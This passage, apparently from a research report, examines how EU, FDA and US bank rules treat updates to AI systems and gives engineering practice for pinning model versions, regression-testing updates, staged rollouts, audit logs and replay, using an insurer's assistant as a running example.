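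Article 15 requires developers of systems that keep learning after release to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs. Suppose a hiring tool ranks graduates of one university too highly, managers hire more of them, and the tool then learns from those decisions. The bias could grow with each round. The rule clearly covers this case, but it may not cover a tool with fixed weights that retrieves its own past rankings as evidence. That tool creates a similar feedback loop, but whether it "continues to learn" is debatable.

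### When does an update create a new system?

A provider must assess a high-risk system against the Act's requirements before selling it. The European Commission's *Article 43* requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". The Act defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. The European Commission's *Recital 128* gives a new operating system and a new software architecture as examples of changes that may affect compliance.

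As an exception, changes to a system that keeps learning do not count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance, assessed them and described them in the technical documentation. For example, the maker of a hiring tool might plan to retrain it every month on new applications and set limits on how far its error rates may differ between men and women. Retraining within those limits would not require a new assessment.

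The exception encourages providers to think about future updates before release, but it also gives them a reason to describe those updates broadly. An auditor would learn almost nothing from a plan that just mentions "periodic model improvements." For most of the listed uses, including hiring, the provider carries out the assessment itself, so the same company decides what to plan, whether a later change is substantial and whether the changed system complies.

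CERRE describes several changes to a hiring tool that are hard to classify. The vendor might replace the underlying language model with a newer version, which could change the tool's accuracy considerably. The employer might lower the score needed for the shortlist without changing the code. Revised system prompts and new data sources can also affect compliance, but the Act has no clear rule for when they do. It is similarly unclear when a routing change affects compliance, since sending some applicants' files to a cheaper model could affect accuracy even if both models were part of the original product.

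It is also unclear whether an A/B test that gives a new version to, say, 5% of users counts as research on a future product or as the release of a modified one. A series of minor changes can also add up to a substantial one, and CERRE suggests that regulators could require periodic checks for this. Such checks are a sensible safeguard because they would limit slow drift without restricting routine updates.

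Some effects of an update appear only when systems work together. In one of CERRE's examples, a hospital uses one program to estimate each patient's risk before surgery, and a second program uses that estimate to decide when to raise an alarm after surgery. An update makes the first program more accurate for elderly patients but also changes what a "high-risk" score means. The second program may now give worse alarms even though nobody has changed it, and neither maker has necessarily made a substantial modification.

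The second maker may not know about the update. CERRE finds that the Act contains little on how companies should tell each other about changes. The 2026 amendments help somewhat by requiring a company that supplies an AI model for a high-risk system to agree in writing with the system's provider on the information and access the provider needs to comply. Breaches can lead to fines. Notice of model updates would be an obvious thing to include in the agreement, but the law does not explicitly require it.

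If a company puts a high-risk system on the market before the European Union's new rules apply, the rules will cover it only after a significant change to its design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. Companies with other systems therefore have a reason to avoid large updates or to describe them as minor. The amendments do not specify whether a new system prompt or search index counts as a design change.

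### Duties that already apply to general-purpose models

General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, have separate obligations under the AI Act. The law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* explains that the 2026 changes did not delay the obligations that already applied. Providers must keep technical documentation up to date for the EU's AI Office, which supervises these models, and give information to companies that build on them. Some exceptions apply to open-source models.

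These duties could help a business customer, but they don't give the public a list of changes. They also focus on the model. Abraham and Bucknall point out that the European Commission's guidelines measure modifications partly by the computing power used, which suits fine-tuning. A new system prompt uses no training computation, but it can change every answer a chatbot gives.

### Medical devices with planned changes

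The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more developed system for approving changes in advance. Its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) covers medical devices that use AI. The manufacturer submits a plan that describes the changes it expects to make, how it will develop and test them, and their possible benefits and risks. The lawyers Brown and Szewczyk (2025) explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that once the FDA has authorised the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each one.

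Suppose a company sells software that finds fractures in X-rays. Its plan might allow it to retrain the software every three months on images from new scanners, and to release each new version only if it finds at least 95% of fractures in a fixed set of test images. A version that passes could go to hospitals without another application. Extending the software to look for tumours as well would fall outside the plan and probably need a new application.

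This approach gives auditors a much clearer standard than the phrase "substantial modification", because the manufacturer sets the test before it knows the result. The regulator also reviews the plan, whereas the maker of a hiring tool in the EU would assess its own. The December 2024 guidance added a section on version control for devices with such plans, according to RAPS (2024), a professional society for regulatory specialists.

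The approach works less well if a device depends on another company's hosted language model. The manufacturer could include new prompts or an updated collection of medical documents in its plan, with tests for each, but it could not plan for changes its supplier makes to routing or safety filters without notice. Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, warns that updates to models, prompts and retrieved documents can alter a regulated product's behaviour without visible change to the product's own code. A manufacturer therefore needs either a contract that guarantees notice or a model it runs itself.

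### Static models in medicine factories

The strictest approach to change is in Annex 22, a draft that the EU has not adopted. It would add rules on AI to the EU's guide to good manufacturing practice for medicines. *EU GMP Annex 22* (2026), a guide from IntuitionLabs, which provides AI services to drug makers, reports that the public consultation closed on 7 October 2025. IntuitionLabs still described the text as a draft in October 2026.

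For critical uses, such as those that affect patient safety, the draft allows only deterministic models that are static, meaning they do not learn during use. It also excludes generative AI and large language models. A factory could use a fixed image classifier to inspect tablets for cracks, but could not let it adjust itself after each batch.

GMP Publishing's *Annex 22* news page reports that many of those consulted supported allowing generative AI, and that the European Medicines Agency was reconsidering the draft. The agency planned a workshop on the subject for 30 June and 1 July 2026. The case for reconsidering the ban is stronger now that a factory could run a language model in one of the deterministic modes described earlier, though the factory would still have to show that the answers were correct.

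Even if a model is static, staff might edit the database of factory procedures it retrieves from. A final version of Annex 22 that allowed language models would need to specify whether the database and system prompt must also stay fixed after testing.

### Banks and the missing guidance on generative AI

In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other US bank regulators replaced their 15-year-old guidance on model risk with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It advises them to validate a model before first using it and to keep checking that it works as expected. It says that how often they validate a model should depend partly on how often and how much the model changes. It also advises banks to monitor models they buy from vendors, even if the vendor keeps the code and data secret.

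This advice would suit hosted language models well, but a footnote in the guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance is also not enforceable. Supervisors will not criticize a bank just for ignoring it, although they can still act against unsafe or illegal practices.

The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell notes that regulators' general expectations about risk management still apply when banks use language models, and that the regulators plan to ask for comments on banks' use of generative AI. But these expectations do not specify whether a bank should validate its system again after a provider changes a model, or which versions and prompts it should record.

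The exclusion is especially awkward when a bank feeds a language model's output into a traditional statistical model. For example, a language model might extract a loan applicant's monthly income from payslips, which the statistical model then uses to calculate a credit score. The guidance covers the statistical model, including the quality of its inputs, but not the language model that supplies them. If an update makes the language model count a one-off bonus as regular income, the credit score will change even though the statistical model is the same. A bank that monitors only the statistical model might notice more loans going unpaid, but it would have no record of the update that caused the problem.

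## How can teams keep an application stable and reconstruct its past outputs?

Companies that build on hosted models can't count on providers or regulators to tell them which update changed an answer, so they need their own controls and records. For example, an insurer might run an assistant that answers customers' questions about home insurance. The assistant retrieves passages from policy documents, reads a few public websites, such as flood-warning pages, and can open a claim. The model's provider has just released a new snapshot and will switch off the old one in 60 days.

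### List every part that can change

The team starts by writing down everything that could alter an answer and fixing what it can:

| Part | How the team fixes it | What it still can't control |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Calls a dated snapshot, never an alias | The provider's routing and safety filters, and the retirement date |
| System prompt and tool descriptions | Stores every version, as it does for program code | – |
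| Settings, such as temperature | Sends each one explicitly instead of relying on defaults | A newer model may reject a setting the old one accepted |
| Policy documents | Keeps dated copies of the collection and its search index | – |
| Websites | Limits the assistant to an approved list | The text of the pages |
| Software that reads the answers | Numbers each release | – |
| AI grader that marks the tests | Pins a snapshot of it too | Its retirement date |

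The team then gives the whole list one release number. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) recommends rolling back the complete configuration, not the model alone. Suppose an update replaces both the language model and the program that turns policy passages into lists of numbers for searching. Lists from two such programs aren't comparable, so the old search software can't use the new index. A team that restored only the language model would be running a combination it had never tested.

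Keeping the model's name in one configuration file also helps. In *When the Model Retires*, Kim (2026) examined public code changes that replaced retired models and found that developers had to edit the program itself in 94% of them.

### Decide in advance what would block the update

*Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes a three-part framework. A *production contract* sets measurable rules for the model's behaviour. A *risk-category-based regression suite* groups test cases by the kind of harm a failure could cause, and the team runs each case several times. A *compatibility gate* compares each group's results with the contract and blocks the update if any group falls short. The team can then revise the prompt, change the workflow or switch to a fallback, and test again.

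The insurer's contract might look like this:

| Category | Example | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | "Does my policy cover a burst pipe while I'm away?" | No significant fall in accuracy |
| Claim forms | A form that other software has to read | Every form has the correct format |
| Injuries | "The ceiling fell on my son." | The assistant always refers the customer to a person |
| Outside its role | "Should he see a doctor about his headache?" | The assistant gives no medical advice |

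Scoring each category separately matters because a serious failure in a small category may barely change the overall score. If 20 of 1,000 test cases involve injuries and the new version mishandles all of them, the overall score falls by only two percentage points.

The evidence for the framework is thin. Chishti and colleagues wrote 25 programming prompts and ran each three to five times, by hand, on seven Claude models through the public website. Database and login code stayed fairly stable, while tasks that required a strict output format varied more. For example, Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript when the prompt specified Python, and Opus 4.5 wrapped its outputs in extra data. One database function from Sonnet 4 passed every test on one day and failed a test the next. The researchers took this as a sign that the provider had changed its systems without announcing it, but ordinary variation between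 runs is at least as likely an explanation. A model that fails a test 20% of the time will pass it five times in a row about a third of the time (0.8⁵). The researchers admit that they chose their thresholds by intuition, and they did not try the gate on a working product.

Verint, which sells customer-service software, has used a similar procedure in production. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company replaced Claude 3 Haiku in a question-answering service that handles 5.3 million chats a month. Verint rejected two candidates for breaking the required output format, three because it couldn't confidently show that they improved correctness, and one for being slow. It chose Qwen3-32B for most uses and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite for processing files. The old prompt worked about as well with Nova 2 Lite as several rewritten ones.

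That result supports the consultancy Thoughtworks' advice in *AI Assurance* (Badagi, Sen and colleagues, 2026) to test a new model with the existing prompt before changing the prompt. Otherwise, teams can't tell which change caused a new error. Thoughtworks also says a test set needs borderline requests, attempts to misuse the system, and past failures that the team has fixed. The insurer should add conversations that customers resume after a long break, since the Claude Code bug of March 2026 appeared only in such sessions.

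### Count the requests that take a different path

A quick comparison looks only at what kind of thing the assistant did with each request. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, define a drift statistic for this:

*D* = Pr[*g*_old(*x*) ≠ *g*_new(*x*)]

Here *g* is the type of outcome a version produces for request *x*, such as answering, declining, referring the customer to a person or approving an action. Suppose the new version refers 50 of 1,000 test requests that the old one answered, and answers 30 that the old one referred. Then *D* is 80/1,000, or 8%, although the referral rate has risen by only two percentage points. The 30 requests that no longer reach a person are the ones to read first.

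The statistic misses any change within a type of outcome. If an update changes the answer a customer gets from "the policy covers a burst pipe" to "the policy doesn't cover a burst pipe", both outcomes count as answers and *D* doesn't change. Abbas and colleagues therefore pair it with scores for correctness. They also point out that a change may be an improvement.

Random variation also raises *D*. If two runs of the old version differ on 6% of requests, a *D* of 8% is weak evidence of the update's effect. *RADE* is a conceptual paper with no experiments, so it offers no evidence about what value of *D* should worry a team.

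### How many test cases are enough?

Suppose the old version answers 80% of coverage questions correctly and the insurer wants to notice a fall to 77%. If each version answers a separate set of questions, the number needed per version is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of this size. With *p*₁ = 0.80 and *p*₂ = 0.77, the result is about 2,900 questions per version, or 5,800 in all, and few insurers have that many questions with agreed answers.

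Using the same questions for both versions makes a fall easier to detect, as in the OWE-Bench comparison. Suppose 1,000 shared cases give these results:

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 740 | 60 |
| Old version wrong | 40 | 160 |

Accuracy has fallen from 80% to 78%. Treating the two scores as independent gives a p-value of 27%, which is no evidence of a decline. McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, uses only the 100 cases on which one version was right and the other wrong:

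(60 − 40)² / (60 + 40) = 4

This corresponds to a p-value of 4.6%, just under the usual limit.

*When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) uses an exact form of the test. If the update made no difference to accuracy, each of the 100 changed cases would be equally likely to be a decline or an improvement. The chance of 60 or more declines would then be 2.8%. Including the chance of 60 or more improvements raises the figure to 5.7%, just over the limit. The team should therefore choose its test before it sees the results.

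For shared cases, the number required is roughly

*n* = 7.84 × (share of cases that change) / (fall in accuracy)²

where 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)². If 10% of cases change, detecting a fall of three points takes about 870 cases instead of 2,900 per version. Kübler and colleagues report that their method can attribute falls as small as 0.3% to real degradation. They also recommend removing cases that are unlikely to change, since these add cost without helping to detect a decline, and they cut one public benchmark almost in half this way while keeping most of the cases that changed. The insurer could do the same with easy coverage questions, but it should keep the injury cases even if no version has ever failed one.

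Tests on small categories can also miss failures. If the new version handles all 50 injury cases correctly, its true failure rate could still be as high as 5.8%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 cases without a failure. A team that tests 20 categories separately at the 5% level has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm if nothing has changed and the tests are independent.

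### Repeated runs and AI graders

Some changed cases reflect luck in a single run. Averaging several runs of each case reduces this noise:

SE = √[(*V*_cases + *V*_runs / *k*) / *n*]

*V*_cases measures how much the real difference between the versions varies from case to case, *V*_runs measures variation between runs of the same case, and *k* is the number of runs per case. With 1,000 cases, *V*_cases = 0.02 and *V*_runs = 0.08, the standard error is 1.0 point with one run per case and 0.6 points with five. Adding more runs cannot reduce it below 0.45 points.

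*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) found that when two models answer the same questions, results usually vary more between runs than between cases. On a test of 164 programming problems, the smallest detectable difference between two typical models was about 11 points when they answered separate questions, 8 points when they answered the same questions, and 2 to 4 points when repeated runs were also averaged. For a team with few marked cases, extra runs are often an inexpensive way to detect smaller differences.

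People can't mark thousands of answers for every update, so teams often use another language model as a grader. If the grader accepts a share *s* of right answers and a share *f* of wrong ones, a system with true accuracy *θ* gets the score

score = *θs* + (1 − *θ*)*f*

Casey and colleagues checked five automatic measures against human judgments. On the company's own questions, the best measure accepted 90.5% of right answers and 37.5% of wrong ones. At a true accuracy of 80%, these two kinds of error happen to nearly cancel out, giving a score of 79.9%. At a true accuracy of 77%, the score is 78.3%, so a three-point fall appears as 1.6 points. If each version were tested on separate questions, detecting that fall would take about 10,300 questions per version, compared with 2,900 with error-free grading.

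The team can correct the score by rearranging the formula:

*θ* = (score − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

It has to estimate *s* and *f* from a sample of answers that people have also marked. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) calls for confidence intervals that include the uncertainty from this sample. That uncertainty can be large. Verint's 90% interval for its 37.5% figure ran from 19% to 58%.

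A correction can also make matters worse if the grader treats the two versions differently. Suppose the new version writes more persuasively, and the grader accepts half of its wrong answers. Its true accuracy of 77% then produces a score of 81.2%, so the decline looks like an improvement. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found a real case on biology questions, where a correction that assumed the same grading errors for both models ranked the less accurate one higher with high confidence. People should therefore grade a sample of answers from each version, though this reduces the saving.

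### Release the update in stages

An update that passes the gate can still fail on requests the team did not foresee. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) describes a four-stage rollout: a test on fixed prompts, shadow traffic, a canary release and a full release.

With shadow traffic, the insurer sends copies of live requests to the new version and records its answers without showing them to customers. The team must disconnect the new version from the tool that opens claims, or a copied request would open a second claim. Both versions answer the same requests, so McNemar's test works here too. People need to mark only the pairs of answers that reach different conclusions, which makes the comparison much less work.

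In a canary release, a small share of customers gets the new version. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) suggests sending it 5–10% of traffic and watching it for 24 to 48 hours. Teams can assign each customer to one version so that nobody switches in the middle of a conversation.

A canary quickly reveals slow replies, broken claim forms and a jump in referrals, but it is much less likely to catch rare or subtle errors. If the insurer gets 10,000 requests a day, a 5% canary handles 1,000 in two days. An error that affects one request in 1,000 has a 37% chance of not occurring in that time. Bad advice about coverage may go unnoticed until a customer makes a claim months later, so staff should also read a random sample of the canary's answers.

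Before the release starts, the team should write down what would trigger a rollback, such as a single injury report that did not reach a person. Returning to the previous release is quick, but it can't undo a claim or withdraw advice. The insurer needs a log to find the customers who received bad answers.

Teams keep testing after full release because a provider can change how it serves a pinned model. Badagi and colleagues recommend running the prompt tests at least daily and flagging any prompt whose score falls by more than 5% in a week. On a set of 100 cases, a 5% drop is only a handful of answers, so it makes sense to investigate a flagged prompt before rolling back. Badagi and colleagues also turn every incident into a new test case.

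### What belongs in the audit log?

Suppose an insurer's assistant tells a customer in June that their policy covers a burst pipe, and in September the customer complains that the insurer has refused to pay. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) works through a similar scenario, in which a bank's assistant recommends an unsuitable mortgage. The investigators need the model version, prompt templates, settings, rollout controls and approvals that were in force on the day of the recommendation. In many companies, these are scattered across tools and email threads.

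For each answer, the insurer's log should hold:

| Item | What to record |
|---|---|
| Request | The customer's message and the earlier conversation |
| Model | Snapshot identifier, provider and any fingerprint returned |
| System prompt | Version number, hash and a stored copy |
| Settings | The values the software actually sent |
| Tool calls | Each call in order, with its inputs, results, errors and retries |
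| Retrieved text | The passages the model received, with addresses, retrieval times and hashes |
| Output | The model's raw text and the message the customer saw |
| Time and release | Exact time, release number, canary group and who approved the release |

Small gaps in a log can mislead an investigator. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) analysed 2,957 recorded runs of agents on invented financial cases. The logs gave a temperature of zero for Claude models, although the software had never sent one. When the software couldn't read a decision in the model's answer, it filled in a default, and the log did not mark which decisions were defaults. Some records also had empty lists where the tools' results should have been.

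The insurer also has to show that nobody altered the log after the complaint. A common method is to include the previous entry's hash in each new entry, so that changing one entry breaks every later link. Giving the latest hash to an outsider each day stops the insurer from secretly rebuilding the whole chain. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes free software that packages an agent's run in a signed and timestamped record. A signature can reveal later tampering, but it can't show that the software recorded everything.

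### Replaying a run and running it again

To replay the June conversation, the insurer's software follows the recorded steps and returns the stored model outputs and tool results without calling the model. To rerun it, the software sends the request to a model again, with the saved documents or live ones. Seyedkazemi Ardebili calls a rerun on a hosted model a new experiment and not a reproduction. The June record may still be accurate even if the rerun gives a different answer.

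A rerun can also reach the same decision through different actions, which an insurer would miss if it compared only decisions. In one of Khatchadourian's tests, Claude Sonnet 4 reached the same decision in all three runs on 84% of cases, but it used the same tools in the same order on only 26%. For one faulty trade record, the model decided on quarantine in every run but called the tool that alerts a person in only one.

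Replay is most useful for testing repairs to the software around the model. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) records every model call, tool call and routing decision in a run. In its "cut-point replay", chosen steps run with new code while the rest return their recorded results. In one example, an agent asked to sell about $1,000 of stock sells 1,000 shares, worth about $190,000. The test replays the model's faulty order and runs the new version of the trading tool to see whether its added limit blocks the sale.

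On six such incidents, the tests failed the faulty code and passed the repaired code every time. Chawla and Koul then made 192 small alterations to the repaired tools. The tests caught every alteration that let the original unsafe action through. A test that replayed every step caught none, because it never ran the altered tool. Full replay gave identical results 20 times in a row, but this is a weak result because the benchmark's models were simple stand-ins that always gave the same output. The researchers wrote the incidents, repairs and tests together, so the study shows that the method works as designed but doesn't measure how many real faults it would catch.

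A replay can also differ from the original run in ways that its printed output doesn't show. In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) re-executed the recorded code from 71 failed agent runs in a set of simulated apps. In 42 of them, the printed output, database changes and test results all matched the originals. That rose to 68 when they reset the random number generator before every step. Most of the mismatches that the reset removed were harmless differences in text about when a login expires. But in four runs, the database contents differed even though the printed output and test results matched. The insurer's replay may likewise print the right message but write the wrong claim record.

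Old recordings can't show how a new model would have behaved. In *The Replay Gap*, Gonuguntla (2026) switched the model behind software-repair agents 30% of the way through each run. On average, only 3–8% of the original run's remaining steps still applied. When the same model continued, 27% still applied for one model and 74% for the other, so the switch caused much of the divergence. Both models were small and solved almost none of the tasks, and stronger ones might diverge less. Still, the insurer should take realistic opening questions from its logs and let the new version continue each conversation itself.

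Some projects record an agent's runs for a different purpose, to avoid calling the model again. *Get Experience from Practice* (2025) reuses recorded experience on similar tasks and does not aim to copy the run exactly. *Good to Go* (2026) runs a periodic task once with a model, turns the tool calls into a template, and then repeats the steps with current values and no model. It reports 99% success and 99% fewer tokens. An insurer could use this for a daily check of flood warnings, but not for customers' questions, which differ every time.

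### Depend on the model for less

An insurer can often avoid repeatability problems by using the model only to extract numbers and ordinary code to calculate the payment. Suppose a customer has an $8,000 loss, a $500 deductible and a $5,000 limit. Subtracting the deductible before applying the limit gives a payment of $5,000, while applying the limit first gives $4,500. The policy determines which order is right, but a model might use a different order on different days. The code always uses the same order, and engineers can test it like any other software.

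A constrained output format also limits variation. The model could choose "covered", "not covered", "depends" or "cannot determine", and give a clause number and an exact quotation. Software can reject any other value, check that the quotation appears in the policy and build the customer's message from a template. The choice may still be wrong, but the insurer can compare two versions without judging their prose. Verint's service has a similar flag for "I don't know". Claude 3 Haiku used the flag on 11.7% of the company's own questions, and its main replacement, Qwen3-32B, used it on 3.2%.

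Abstention, or declining to answer, works only if the system can tell which cases are risky. As in the triage example, disagreement between repeated runs can serve as the signal. Referrals cost money, and Abbas and colleagues give a formula for the trade-off. Without its term for retries, the expected cost of a request is

*c* + *qh* + *pL*

where *c* is the cost of the model's answer, *q* the share of requests that go to a person, *h* the cost of each review, *p* the chance of an error that reaches the customer, and *L* the damage from that error. Suppose an answer costs 2 cents, a review $6 and an error $200, and the model is wrong 2% of the time:

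| Policy | Expected cost per request |
|---|---|
| No review | $4.02 |
| Review the riskiest 10%, which contain 70% of the errors | $1.82 |
| Review everything | $6.02 |

These figures hold only if reviewers catch every error they see. If they catch half, the cost of selective review rises to $3.22. Missed errors are a realistic worry because Abbas and colleagues cite evidence that even experts rely too much on automated suggestions. Abbas and colleagues also insist that *L* must include the harm to customers, and that some harms need a strict limit instead of a price. A missed injury needs such a limit.

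One recommendation is to separate the ability to write text from the authority to act. For example, the assistant could draft a letter about a refund while a separate check determines whether the refund is paid, so a change in the model's wording can't trigger a payment by itself.

### What stability costs

Pinning a snapshot keeps the model fixed only until the provider retires it. Kim estimates that 82% of the changes that moved projects off now-retired models came after the shutdown date. Popular projects were no better prepared than obscure ones. Longer notice seems to help. Late moves made up 79–97% of moves off Anthropic models retired with 60 to 62 days' notice, but only 14% of moves off an OpenAI service retired with a year's notice. Moving off that service required a more extensive rewrite, which may also have encouraged developers to plan.

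Only 40% of a checked sample of late changes were clearly repairs, so a late move does not always mean a broken product. But some failures are hard to notice. When its model was missing, one application that identified dog breeds labelled every animal a golden retriever. The insurer should put retirement dates in its calendar and start testing the successor on the day of the announcement, because marking test answers and running a canary can easily take most of 60 days.

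Test sets also become outdated, because some of the stored answers become wrong when the insurer rewrites its policies. Engineers who repeatedly adjust the prompt against the same cases may improve the score without improving the assistant. Keeping some cases hidden until the final check reduces this risk. Whenever the team replaces cases, it has to run the current version of the assistant on the new set.

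A complete log contains sensitive details such as injuries, addresses and family disputes. Zhou counts keeping sensitive prompts in logs for longer than the rules allow as a privacy failure. Chronicle removes sensitive values before it saves anything, but rerunning the edited request may give a different answer from the original. The insurer could keep the full text encrypted, restrict who can read it and delete it once the period for disputes has passed. If the permanent chain contains only hashes of the encrypted text, deleting the text leaves the chain intact.

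Freezing a model also preserves its mistakes. In the example with 1,000 shared cases, an insurer that rejects the update avoids 60 new errors but keeps 40 old ones that the new version corrects. If those 40 include a way to trick the assistant into revealing another customer's claim, waiting for a better update could be more dangerous than accepting this one. The team might then use the new version for most requests and refer the affected coverage questions to staff until it has fixed the errors.
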